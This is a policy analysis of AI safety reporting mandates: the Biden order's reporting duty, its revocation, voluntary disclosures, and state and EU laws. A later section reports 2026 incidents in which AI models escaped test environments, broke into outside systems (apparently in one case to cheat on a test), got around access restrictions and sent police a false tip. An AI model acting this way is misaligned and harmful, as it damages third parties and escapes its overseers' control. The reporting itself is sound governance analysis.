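A developer can estimate a model's training compute from its size and the amount of text it learned from. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, and Commerce's proposal counted such a step as two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations again. The usual rule of thumb is therefore six operations per parameter per token:

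training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is 36 per cent of the general threshold, so the company would not have to report the model. It would cross the threshold by training the same model on about 42 trillion tokens, or a model with 1.2 trillion parameters on the original 15 trillion.

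The company could check this figure against its hardware. A cluster at the reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second might achieve 40 per cent of that capacity in practice. It would then take about 29 days to train a model at the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

The total can depend on what the developer counts as one training run. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model on text and another 4 × 10²⁵ to improve it by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The order counted the computing power used to train the model, so the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is over the threshold. Commerce's proposal applied to a "training run". Its definition of training covered both stages, but a company might have argued that they were separate runs, each below the threshold.

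### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Congress had passed no law requiring AI developers to report, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Presidents have mostly used this Korean War law to have the government's orders filled first or to pay for more production. Section 4.2 of the order apparently relied on section 705 of the Act, a milder power that lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) reports that the government has mostly used section 705 to survey industries that matter to defence. It had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

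Critics objected that the Act is about production. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argued that the government may collect information under the Act only to help secure the goods and services the country needs for its defence. Past presidents had used the Act for physical goods and shortages, and AI was not in short supply. Mehra also noted that the order aimed to reduce fraud, bias and job losses, and inferred that officials wanted the information to help write future regulations. A court might also have applied the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to read a vague law as granting a power of great economic or political importance. Courts had mainly applied the doctrine to agencies' regulations, but Mehra argued that they might extend it to a president's order.

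Bullock and colleagues found the public arguments against the order weak. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act doesn't require an emergency, and the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. They considered safety testing as much a part of making a sophisticated product as moulding its parts. They also cited a 2018 survey of suppliers for a military transport aircraft, which included more than ten pages on the companies' security spending.

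Bullock and colleagues are more convincing than Mehra on whether the government could ask these questions at all. Mehra quoted aims from other parts of the order, but section 4.2 itself refers to national defence and critical infrastructure. Commerce later explained more specifically that makers of military equipment were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and hard to attack.

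The order was more vulnerable in requiring information "on an ongoing basis", because earlier surveys had recorded an industry's condition at one time. Bullock and colleagues called both this requirement and such an aggressive peacetime use of section 705 unusual. They noted that President George H. W. Bush had objected in 1992 to collecting this kind of data from companies in peacetime, although his remark had no legal force.

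No court ruled on whether section 705 of the Defense Production Act authorized the reports. Nobody had sued to stop them by July 2024. The foundation linked to Americans for Prosperity (2024), a conservative campaign group, had sued that January, but only to obtain records about why the administration had used the Act. By contrast, a court struck down the Pediatric Rule on drug trials in children after it had been in force for three and a half years, ruling that the agency had exceeded its powers. The AI mandate ended without such a ruling, so a later president could try section 705 again.

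In February 2026 Trump's defence secretary threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the AI developer Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, observed that this would be far more coercive than the reporting duty, which Republicans had called overreach.

The Act also needs regular renewal. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress did not extend it until November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Section 705 is not among the Act's few permanent provisions, so even if Biden's order had survived, its legal basis would have lapsed for several weeks that autumn.

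### The survey and the proposal for quarterly reports

The order gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop these models. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said the same day that companies would have to share safety data "every time they train a new large language model". Three days later, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024), a summary of progress under the order, that the government had used the Act to "compel" developers to report.

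The survey seems to have been more modest than these statements suggested. Bullock and colleagues found that by July the government had published almost nothing about what companies had to report. In September the bureau called the survey a "pilot survey" in its announcement, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The rule it proposed that month would have required companies to report any changes since they answered the survey. That suggests the survey was a single request, and that companies had no standing duty to update their answers.

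The proposed rule would have created a routine:

1. Each quarter, a company would email the bureau if it was carrying out a training run above the threshold or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to within six months.
2. The bureau would send questions on the subjects listed in the order and other matters of safety and national security. The company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct them. It would have seven days to answer requests for clarification.
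4. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop writing.

The last step would have let the bureau distinguish a company that had nothing to report from one that had stopped reporting.

The bureau estimated that the reports would take the companies 5,000 hours a year in total. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks' work for one person. The bureau described the companies as "well-resourced", so they could easily have done this work. Mehra expected the costs to be economically significant, counting delays to new products as well as paperwork, but gave no figure.

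Public comments closed on 11 October 2024, and the bureau never finalized the rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed it as a proposal, based on a copy from mid-November. Even if the bureau had finalized the rule by the end of the year, the first quarterly notifications would have been due on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order.

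### What companies filed

At least some companies answered the survey. In the proposed rule, the bureau says it "collected information" through the survey and refers to companies that completed it. The bureau did not disclose how many companies responded, which ones they were or what they reported.

Official sources don't show whether any model crossed the threshold while the order was in force. In September 2024 the bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and said that the lowest threshold for reporting "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". Its source for the statement about models in use was a public survey of large models that the research group Epoch AI had published in April, not companies' confidential answers. The word "virtually" allows for an exception, and the bureau does not appear to have published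 any figure for the order's last four months.

Companies may have had much to report even if no finished model had exceeded the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, because the duty also covered companies that only planned to train such a model. Their reports could have described future training and security measures without including test results for any model above the threshold.

### The revocation

Trump revoked the order through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which cancelled 78 orders and memorandums on subjects from climate to immigration. Biden's AI order is the 59th on the list. Some law-firm notes give the wrong number for the revoking order, perhaps because Trump signed another order, 14179, three days later. The opening section of 14179 states that it "revokes certain existing AI policies", but the order refers to Biden's as already revoked. Trump confirmed that 14148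 had revoked Biden's order in a letter to Congress of 17 March, published with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025) required the president's advisers on science, AI and national security to immediately review all actions agencies had taken under Biden's order and identify any that might stand in the way of American dominance in AI. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions "as appropriate", and to grant companies whatever exemptions they could in the meantime.

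Neither of Trump's orders mentions the survey or the proposed rule, and Commerce does not appear to have published a notice ending either. Biden's order had told Commerce to collect the reports, but the power to do so came from the Defense Production Act. Commerce could therefore have kept asking companies for the same information at least until the Act expired that September, but there is no public evidence that it did. The companies had already answered the only known survey and had no later deadline to meet, so the reports could end without any formal step once Commerce stopped asking.

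In June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting companies to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to examine advanced models before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The White House said it had completed the details on 1 August, and a month later a campaign group sued to see them, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

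### Why before and after are hard to compare

The reports were confidential because the Defense Production Act forbids the government to publish what it collects under section 705 unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm national defence. Researchers don't know how many companies reported or how candid they were, so they have no baseline for calculating a retention rate. As with the chemical plants' reports, unraveling could not work because outsiders could not see which companies had stopped reporting.

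The mandate also lasted under fifteen months, never produced a final rule, and was revoked less than a year after the survey. British companies had published compulsory quarterly reports for about seven years when that duty ended, and chemical plants had filed security reports for sixteen. Those firms had staff and procedures for regular reporting. AI developers had answered one survey, and Trump had promised before the election to repeal the order, so they had little reason to build a reporting system that they might have kept using after it was revoked.

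Section 4.2 required companies to report information to the government but not to publish it. AI developers' public disclosures since January 2025 are therefore evidence about voluntary disclosure and can't show whether the companies kept sending the government the information it used to require.

### Voluntary commitments and testing agreements

Two other arrangements from the same period survived the revocation, and people sometimes confuse them with the mandate.

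| | Legal basis | Companies | What they agreed or had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | None, a public promise | Seven at first, later more than a dozen | Test models, share safety information, invest in security, study risks to society |
| Section 4.2 of the executive order | Defense Production Act | Those above the thresholds or planning to be | Report to Commerce in confidence |
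| Testing agreements with NIST | Voluntary agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic | Give the government access to major new models before and after release |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first commitments. *The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment* (2025), an article by the law firm Covington, lists what they promised. Biden signed the order three months later. Section 4.2 required companies to give the government some of the information they had promised to share, but it didn't require them to study risks to society, as they had also promised. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) was therefore only partly right to report that the order "codifies" these commitments.

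The seven companies resemble early volunteers because they agreed to share safety information before the law required it. But a promise to share is weaker evidence than a record of reports, so they don't count as companies that already reported. Trump's orders did not mention the commitments, which had never created a legal duty for him to revoke. A company could abandon them without breaking the law.

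The testing agreements were with NIST's AI Safety Institute, which the government set up to evaluate advanced models. They let the institute examine models directly, whereas Commerce's survey relied on what companies chose to tell it about their own tests. The Congressional Research Service noted that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and left out some of the leading developers. Neither of Trump's January orders named the agreements, although officials could have included them in the review of earlier actions. If OpenAI or Anthropic kept giving the institute access in 2025, it did so under a separate agreement, so its cooperation doesn't show that it would have kept reporting to Commerce.

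## What AI labs disclosed after the order was revoked

Outsiders can't see what AI developers have told the Commerce Department since January 2025, but they can read what the companies publish, mainly system cards. A system card, which Google, Meta and xAI call a model card, accompanies a model and describes its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Biden's order never required system cards, so they were voluntary before and after Trump revoked it, until laws in Europe and California began to require similar documents.

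### System cards in 2025

In the six months after the revocation, three leading developers released important products with a late system card or none at all.

| Product | Release in 2025 | System card |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports | 2 February | 25 February, 23 days later |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April, 22 days later |
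| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August, 42 days later |

Google described its March release as experimental. The first model card was short and gave little detail about tests for dangerous abilities, though a fuller technical report followed. In August, 60 British members of parliament accused the company of breaking an international safety pledge.

OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 needed no separate card because it was not a frontier model, one at the leading edge of capability. A company that decides for itself which models count as frontier has much the same freedom as a listed company deciding whether a cyberattack is material.

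Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI publicly criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a model card. Unraveling, in which companies disclose because others would take silence as a bad sign, depends on this kind of pressure. xAI later published a card, but by then it had also signed the safety chapter of the EU's new code of practice for general-purpose AI, so the criticism may not have been the reason.

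These delays are weak evidence that the revocation made companies less open. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, while Biden's order was in force, and published the system card 87 days later, a longer delay than any in the table.

Within weeks of the revocation, several companies also published or updated safety frameworks, which explain how a company will judge and manage severe risks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies had promised to publish these frameworks in time for a summit in Paris the following February. The deadline had no legal force, but it led Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to publish frameworks around that time and Google to update its own. xAI published a draft and promised a final version within three months, but took six.

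The disclosures varied a good deal in content. In May 2025, Anthropic reported in its card for Claude Opus 4 that an outside tester, Apollo Research, had advised against releasing an early version because it deceived people so readily. Meta's card for Llama 4, released in April, covered weapons, child safety and cyberattacks in a few paragraphs. In August, Anthropic and OpenAI published results from tests each had run on the other's models.

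Later in 2025, companies that had been late with safety disclosures began to publish them on time. OpenAI released GPT-5 with a system card in August, and Google and xAI did the same for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 in November. By then the EU's rules applied and California had passed its law, so the companies may have improved more because of new mandates than out of goodwill.

Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety report with each new frontier model. A system card published on release day is therefore evidence of compliance, and only disclosures beyond what the law requires are voluntary. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company publishes a system card with every release and a separate risk report every three to six months, and is trying to report more often on how its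 models behave. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for carrying out cyberattacks, and that the company had paused some internal work on the model. California requires developers to publish only when they release a model, so OpenAI announced this earlier than it had to.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Scores on the best-known measure of AI companies' openness fell sharply in the year the order was revoked. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on 100 indicators, each covering whether a company discloses a particular fact, such as the size of its model. The researchers ask each company for a report covering the indicators, and search its public documents if it doesn't submit one.

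The most recent edition, from December 2025, covers 13 companies. Their average score was 40, compared with 58 in 2024. Meta fell from 60 to 31, OpenAI lost 14 points and the French company Mistral lost 37. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and the image generator Midjourney came last with 14 each.

The fall in scores cannot be attributed to the revocation, because the researchers changed the indicators for the first time in 2025. They added subjects and raised the standard for several old ones, so a company could lose points even if it published the same information as the year before.

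The set of companies scored also changed. The researchers scored four for the first time in 2025: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. These four lowered the average for all thirteen companies by about eight points, to 40. Without them, the average would have been 48. Even that figure is not strictly comparable with the 2024 average of 58, which included five companies that the researchers did not score again.

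Most of the indicators also concern matters Biden's order didn't cover. Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use their models and with what effects. The order covered computing power, but only in confidential reports.

The revocation also does little to explain which companies gained or lost points. Mistral, which lost the most points, is based in Paris and had little reason to report to the US Commerce Department. IBM and Writer, both American, improved significantly. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored considerably higher than the rest, perhaps because business customers ask for this information before they buy.

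The participation rate is a better sign of declining willingness because it doesn't depend on how the researchers marked the answers. Of the companies they contacted, 74 per cent submitted a report in 2024 and 30 per cent did in 2025. The nine companies scored in both years all prepared a report in 2024, and all but Mistral and Anthropic did so again in 2025. However, the new indicators may have made the reports more work to prepare.

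Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the promises they made to the Biden administration from July 2023. The average was just over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. On the promise to protect model weights from theft, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers counted only what companies had made public, so a company that scored zero may protect its weights well without describing how. Biden's order also covered the security of model weights, so officials may have known much that the public did not. Because the study gives only one score per company, it can't show whether companies did less after the order was revoked.

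### New mandates in Europe and three states

The EU's AI Act began to apply to general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. The month before, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out how companies can show that they comply. Companies that don't sign the code must still obey the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

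The strictest EU duties generally apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the general threshold in Biden's order. Under the code, the developer of such a model writes a safety framework, sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks before putting it on the market, and reports serious incidents. The deadline for a first incident report ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The AI Office receives all this in confidence. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine companies that breach these duties.

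California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is usually known by its bill number, SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026), a policy group. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same compute threshold as in Biden's order. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a company must:

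1. Publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and protects its models from theft, and then follow it.
2. Publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises its risk assessments and the part that outside evaluators played.
3. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally.
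4. Report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also bans companies from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and Grossman's argument depends on such a ban on lying. Employees who report dangers have legal protection.

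The law therefore restored much of the reporting that section 4.2 of Biden's order had required, including information about tests and security, and made some of it public. It also added a duty to report incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check their claims.

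New York and Illinois then passed laws closely modelled on California's.

| | Models covered | Incident reports | Main difference | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Generally above 10²⁵ operations | Within 2 to 15 days | Detailed reports go to the AI Office in confidence | Duties began 2 August 2025, fines a year later |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | First of the three state laws | In force since 1 January 2026 |
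| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | Within 72 hours | New state oversight office | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California | Required | Independent audits | Enacted in mid-2026 |

Illinois's audits are the main addition to the Californian model. The Illinois legislature sent the bill to the governor on 26 June (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the definitions, requirements and enforcement in the three state laws almost identical. OpenAI has endorsed the laws as the basis of a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, also supports compulsory transparency as a starting point, because the technology changes faster than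 detailed rules can.

For six and a half months, from 20 January to 2 August 2025, no federal, California or EU rule required these companies to report on the safety of their most powerful models. All four releases in the table of late and missing system cards fall in that period. Since then, a large developer that sells its models worldwide has been under at least one mandate, so its reports are poor evidence of what it would disclose voluntarily.

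The state mandates could also be withdrawn. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the Trump administration's attempts to stop states from regulating AI. The consultancy KPMG (2026) warns that the federal government may challenge some state laws under Executive Order 14365. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the administration would need to persuade a court or Congress. But more states may adopt mandates. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a review by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

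### The federal return to reporting in 2026

In June 2026, 17 months after Trump revoked Biden's order, the federal government began asking AI companies for information again. The June order included a 30-day period for examining models before wider release, but companies shared information voluntarily.

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that Trump had cancelled a stricter version more than a week earlier, saying it could hurt American competitiveness. Some officials wanted compulsory testing, but David Sacks, a Trump adviser, secured the voluntary approach and the 30-day limit. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model. Agencies were to develop classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and use the results to decide which models the arrangement covers.

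Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" on 29 September, after a meeting at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the companies made four promises: to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, to give the responsible staff enough authority, to accept outside evaluation, and to have an independent board committee review progress.

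Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The committee's progress reports are internal, and Duball mentions no duty to report to the government or the public. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the agreement as a step towards self-regulation but thought it left open other questions about governing frontier AI.

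In October the government began to ask for incident reports as well. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on government websites, Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to repair any harm. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that at its first formal meeting the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The next day, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary guidance on incidents during training and testing (Hoefer, 2026).

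The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. It classifies an event separately if an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving. It also covers near misses, gives companies channels for reporting them and control incidents to the three agencies, and asks companies to preserve logs and investigate causes.

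Officials used the word "must", but a task force's announcement can't create a legal duty. Creating one requires an act of Congress or a formal demand under an existing law such as the Defense Production Act. The administration does not appear to have made such a demand.

In early December the six companies agreed dates for carrying out their September commitment. By 31 December 2026 each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Any of the six covered by Illinois's law will need an independent audit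 anyway, so hiring an auditor won't show much about their willingness to act voluntarily.

None of the four federal measures carries its own penalty, but other laws could make the promises partly enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, and breaking a public promise about safety might count as deception. Duball pointed out that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC, when he listed the agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites press reports from the time that the FTC was nevertheless investigating OpenAI and other developers. Companies that sell shares to the public must also avoid misleading investors. Anthropic's prospectus for its planned share sale warns of "significant and unpredictable legal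 claims".

At present, therefore, the enforceable duties come from the EU and California, with New York's to follow.

### The incidents of 2026

Several AI developers reported serious failures in 2026, and no American law appears to have required them to. In July, two OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on a test. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July.

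The announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Nine days later, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. The company encouraged other developers to do similar reviews. One disclosure had led to another, as in the five-firm example of unraveling.

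Unlike the firms in that example, Anthropic first had to find out whether it had anything to disclose. It searched about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did during a test, and found the three incidents. In August, while assembling material to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts. These contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no further incidents as severe.

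The fourth incident had therefore gone unnoticed in Anthropic's files for about seven months. This is Dye's problem in a different form, because the company had the records but had not looked at them. A duty to report incidents once they are discovered would not have helped. The incident was discovered partly because an outside evaluator was going to read the transcripts.

Google was slower to disclose that its Gemini model, in a test in May, had guessed passwords or other credentials to get into three real companies' websites. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), citing The Verge, reports that Google did not disclose this until the Wall Street Journal approached it. Google said the model had stopped each time.

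| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | What led to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini enters three companies' websites | May 2026 | September | Questions from a newspaper |
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | July | 21 July | OpenAI's own announcement |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | By July | 30 July | Anthropic's review, after OpenAI's announcement |
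| Claude model enters a fourth organisation's systems | January | 9 September | Anthropic's preparation of records for METR |
| Claude model files 20 incomplete visa applications | May and August | October | Anthropic's own report |
| Claude model sends police a false tip | 18 July | 9 October | Anthropic's own report |

This list contains only incidents that became public, so it cannot show what share of incidents companies disclose. It does show that companies sometimes volunteer information that reflects very badly on them. They may do so partly because they fear exposure, since an organisation whose systems have been entered may notice and say so. That risk is lower for incidents that leave no trace outside the developer.

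### The delay in Philadelphia

The false police tip shows what takes up the time between an incident and a report. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was generating and carrying out example tasks on random web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it used a form to claim that it might have information. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited it from submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached detectives.

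The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September. Police say the company told them on 7 October, nine days later, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), while Anthropic gives the date as 8 October. The police department called "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. About nine-tenths of the delay was in detection. California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so Anthropic would have met it if it had applied.

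The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's October report. In others, Claude models exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a fee or access restriction to reach data. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. It said the cases had little real-world impact. But it withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weak points in their systems, so outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an organisation that scrutinises AI systems, called the voluntary disclosure encouraging but said it showed the need for independent verification.

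### Below California's threshold

California's incident-reporting requirement had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. State officials said the breach did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The law's definitions explain why. A critical safety incident has to be one of four things:

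- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage
- a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

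The Hugging Face breach was a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but it injured nobody. The fourth category fits best, but it requires both deception of the developer and a higher risk of catastrophe. Because New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions, a similar breach would probably fall below their thresholds too.

The federal guidance that followed in October would cover an event like this, since its definition of a control incident doesn't require a victim, but companies can ignore the guidance without penalty. The mandate that carries penalties covers only the rarest and worst incidents. The EU code falls between the two, because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model among the events to report. Those reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the AI Office received one about Hugging Face.

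OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. A month after disclosing the breach, it asked California to strengthen the law by requiring companies to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve their security. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports one expert's view that such rules could also hold back competitors that can't afford the safeguards. Senator Rand Paul made a similar point about big chemical companies. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays", so it may also have wanted its rivals to bear similar costs.

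Disclosure did not protect OpenAI from legal action. A safety group brought a class action over the breach. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, served the company with a subpoena around the start of October and sued it on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices. The suit concerns the lack of safeguards that led to the breach (Huo, 2026; CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026), not a failure to report it. OpenAI might have faced the same claims if Hugging Face had revealed the attack first.

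Other developers may still consider candour risky. Hoefer points out that a good incident report states what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor needs. AI developers that report voluntarily have no assurance of leniency like the one in EPA's Audit Policy. Anthropic published its October report after California had begun investigating OpenAI, so legal risk did not stop it from disclosing less serious incidents. Bonta's lawsuit came five weeks later, and the next severe incident will be a harder test of developers' willingness to disclose.

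## What kept reports coming, and what that implies for AI labs

The older cases are an uneven guide to what AI developers would do without a mandate, but they are a better guide than recent AI disclosures because Europe and California now have mandates.

| Case | Form of withdrawal | Measured retention | Recipient | Remaining mandate | Legal protection | Adverse information | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
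| British quarterly reports, 2014 | Repeal | 91% after about a year, lower later | Investors | Prompt news of price-sensitive events | Unchanged | Little, as firms chose the content | Strong for the first year |
| British pay gap reports, 2020 | Suspension for one round | 62%, or 48% of those yet to file | Public | None | Not an issue | Some | Good counts, but in a pandemic |
| US hospital Covid reports, 2024 | Expiry, with a return expected | 37–42% | CDC | Some state reporting | Not an issue | Little | Fair, from unsourced figures |
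| US drug studies in children, 2002 | Court ruling | Unknown | FDA | None, but a reward remained | Not an issue | Much | Weak on retention, better on the reward |
| European clinical reports, 2018 | Suspension of publication | Firms still filed with the regulator | Public | Canada's, from 2019 | Not an issue | Much | Weak |
| US chemical security reports, 2023 | Expiry | Zero, as the portal closed | CISA, in confidence | Partly overlapping rules | A general scheme only | Much | None on willingness |
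| US cyber threat sharing, 2025 | Expiry of protection, not of a mandate | No count | Other firms, government | None | Lapsed | Little | Weak |
| US broadband breach rule, 2017 | Cancelled before it began | None to measure | Customers, FCC | State breach laws | Not an issue | Much | Weak |
| US toxic release details, 2006 | Partial repeal | Not calculated | Public | State reports and fees | Not an issue | Some | Forecasts only |
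| US AI reports, 2025 | Revocation of an order | Unknown | Commerce, in confidence | None until August 2025 | Confidentiality by statute | Some | None on retention |

Only three of the ten cases give a usable retention rate, and they range from about 40 to 91 per cent.

### Which explanations fit

In the measured cases, reporting held up better after a repeal than after a suspension, even though a firm that expects a mandate to return has more reason to keep its reporting system running. British companies kept up their quarterly reports after a permanent repeal, while most hospitals sent no Covid data even after the CDC had told them that the mandate would return within three months. Expecting a return may still help, but something else mattered more in these cases.

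Hospitals stopped sending data after doing so for years, so money already spent on a reporting system also does not reliably keep reports coming. The work needed for the next report explains the cases better, since many hospitals typed in their figures by hand, while a British company could report in a page of text. Yet firms also drop reports that take little work. Many nursing homes that had to send one vaccination figure left out two similar ones that were voluntary.

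Recipients seem to influence whether a firm reports when they can reward it for reporting or penalize it for not reporting. Wanting the reports isn't enough, since the CDC asked hospitals for their data but could do nothing to a hospital that stopped sending it. Analysts could stop covering a company that no longer reported quarterly, though fund managers later pressed companies to drop reports they found uninformative. Drug companies agreed to study most of the drugs for which they could earn extra months without competitors, but almost none of the off-patent ones.

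The counts don't show that firms stop reporting sooner when the news is bad. Hospitals had little to hide but had the lowest retention rate, and the British employers that didn't file had pay gaps similar to other employers'. Bad news seems to affect what firms put in a report more than whether they issue one. Companies kept publishing quarterly statements but dropped sales and earnings figures from them. Oil and gas companies publicly defended methane reporting while trying to weaken the rules that would raise their reported totals.

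Some disclosures continued because other mandates still required them, as state laws did for broadband providers' breach notices. Other mandates explain little of the continued quarterly reporting in Britain, since few of the companies had a US listing.

The evidence on whether legal protection keeps reports coming is mixed. Companies disclose environmental violations to the EPA partly because it waives penalties, but participation in the government's cyber threat service fell by two-thirds while full legal protection was in force. Protection removes a deterrent, but firms still need a reason to report.

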